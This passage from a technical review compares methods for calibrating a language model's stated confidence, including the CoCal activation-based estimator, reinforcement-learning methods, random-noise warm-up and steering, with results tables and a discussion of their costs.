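Ni and colleagues' own method, Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal), trains a small neural network alongside the language model. During reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, the language model produced 245,760 answers, and a program marked each one right or wrong. CoCal reuses these marked answers to train the small network, which takes the language model's final-layer activations, both at the last token and averaged over the whole response, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Training the small network does not change the language model.

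One version of the estimator learns from right-or-wrong labels. Another uses the success rate over eight attempts as the target for a right answer and 0 as the target for a wrong one. If five of the eight attempts are right, each right answer gets a target of 62.5%, and the eight targets average 39%. This makes the estimator cautious, because if it couldn't tell right attempts from wrong ones, it would learn to give 39% when the true chance was 62.5%.

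The table uses the success-rate version. PostCal is an otherwise similar estimator trained on new answers from the finished model. All the trained methods learned only from mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after RLVR | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
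| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| PostCal | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |

The trained methods have similar ECE on mathematics, and small differences mean little because four of the five test sets have only 30 to 45 problems. On factual questions, CoCal has a much lower ECE than either reinforcement-learning method and also ranks answers better.

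Stating 31% confidence for every factual answer would have given an average ECE of 0.118, almost as low as CoCal's, so CoCal's ECE is less impressive than it looks. However, CoCal reached about the right level of confidence without any factual labels, and unlike a constant, it separates right answers from wrong ones. But on WebQuestions, its confidence averaged only 44%, while the model was right 57% of the time.

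Ni and colleagues suggest that CoCal transfers better than PostCal partly because it also learns from mistakes the model made earlier in training. The two sets of training answers also differ in other ways, so training PostCal on a set with as many wrong answers as CoCal's would help show how much the mistakes matter.

They also argue that training one model on both accuracy and confidence can make it less accurate. On mathematics, RLCR's accuracy was 9.9 points below CoCal's, and DCPO's was 5.0 points below. Part of the difference may come from the response format, since asking the ordinary RLVR model to state its confidence also lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, all three methods scored within 0.6 points of one another. Other studies of RLCR found little average loss in accuracy, so interference seems to be a real risk but not inevitable.

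CoCal adds about 0.2 milliseconds per answer and needs 15 seconds of training once the activations are stored. PostCal needs another 14 hours to sample new answers. A version of CoCal that uses only the question can estimate confidence before the model answers, but its ECE on factual questions is 0.268. CoCal worked across versions of the model saved at different stages of the same training run. It worked less consistently on versions trained for longer with RLCR, so a developer should check the estimator again after major changes to the model.

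### Warming up on random noise

*Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) proposes correcting overconfidence by training a network on random noise before training it on real data. An earlier version, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), describes tests on image classifiers with two to six layers, far smaller than a language model. The main tests used between 500 and 32,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten categories such as cats and trucks.

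An untrained network has random weights, so it can give one category a high probability before it has learned anything. Cheon and Paik first train it on random noise with random labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with the noise, the network reduces its error by giving each of the ten categories a probability near 10%. They then train it on real photographs as usual.

The warm-up lowered ECE at every network depth and amount of training data tested. The benefit remained among networks with equal accuracy, so better accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The warm-up also made the networks less confident on pictures of house numbers, which weren't in their training data.

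KAIST's press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability* presents random starting weights as a possible fundamental cause of overconfidence and connects them to hallucination in generative AI. Cheon and Paik expect the method to work in any network that outputs probabilities, but the image tests don't establish that it works in language models. Much of the overconfidence in chat models comes from post-training, long after the starting weights are set. Overconfidence in the image classifiers also shrank as the amount of training data grew, so starting weights may matter much less in a model trained on a very large corpus. Testing whether the method works in language models would require training one from scratch.

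### Does the model make better decisions?

The methods differ mainly in what a developer needs to use them and in how well they handle a new subject.

| Method | Graded answers | Access | Extra work per answer | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Many | Ability to train the model | A short confidence statement | Moderate on new arithmetic |
| Steering | 50 per training question | Activations, read and changed | A separate confidence request | Moves confidence, calibration untested |
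| Temperature scaling | A small sample | A confidence value or option scores | Almost none | Fails if the size of the error changes |
| Sample agreement | None | Text only | Several more answers | Good ranking, overconfident level |
| Separate estimator | Many, reusable from RLVR | Activations, read only | Almost none | Best ECE in Ni and colleagues' test |
| Noise warm-up | None beyond ordinary training data | Training from the beginning | None | Tested only on images |

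Rescaling, agreement and CoCal don't change the model's decisions, but an outside program can use their numbers to decide when to search the web or ask a person. CoCal is probably the best choice for this if a developer has access to activations and plenty of graded answers. Someone with access only to a model's text could use agreement, then rescale it with graded answers from the same task.

Supervised training and steering could also change what the model does, since both act on the model itself. Kumaran found that pushing a Gemma model's activations towards low confidence made it abstain more often, so steering might change decisions as well as correct the reported confidence. Miao and Ungar steered the model only during a separate request for its confidence, partly because steering it while it solved the problem reduced its accuracy. To find out whether steering improves decisions, researchers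 could let a model solve a problem normally, then steer it only while it chooses whether to give its answer.
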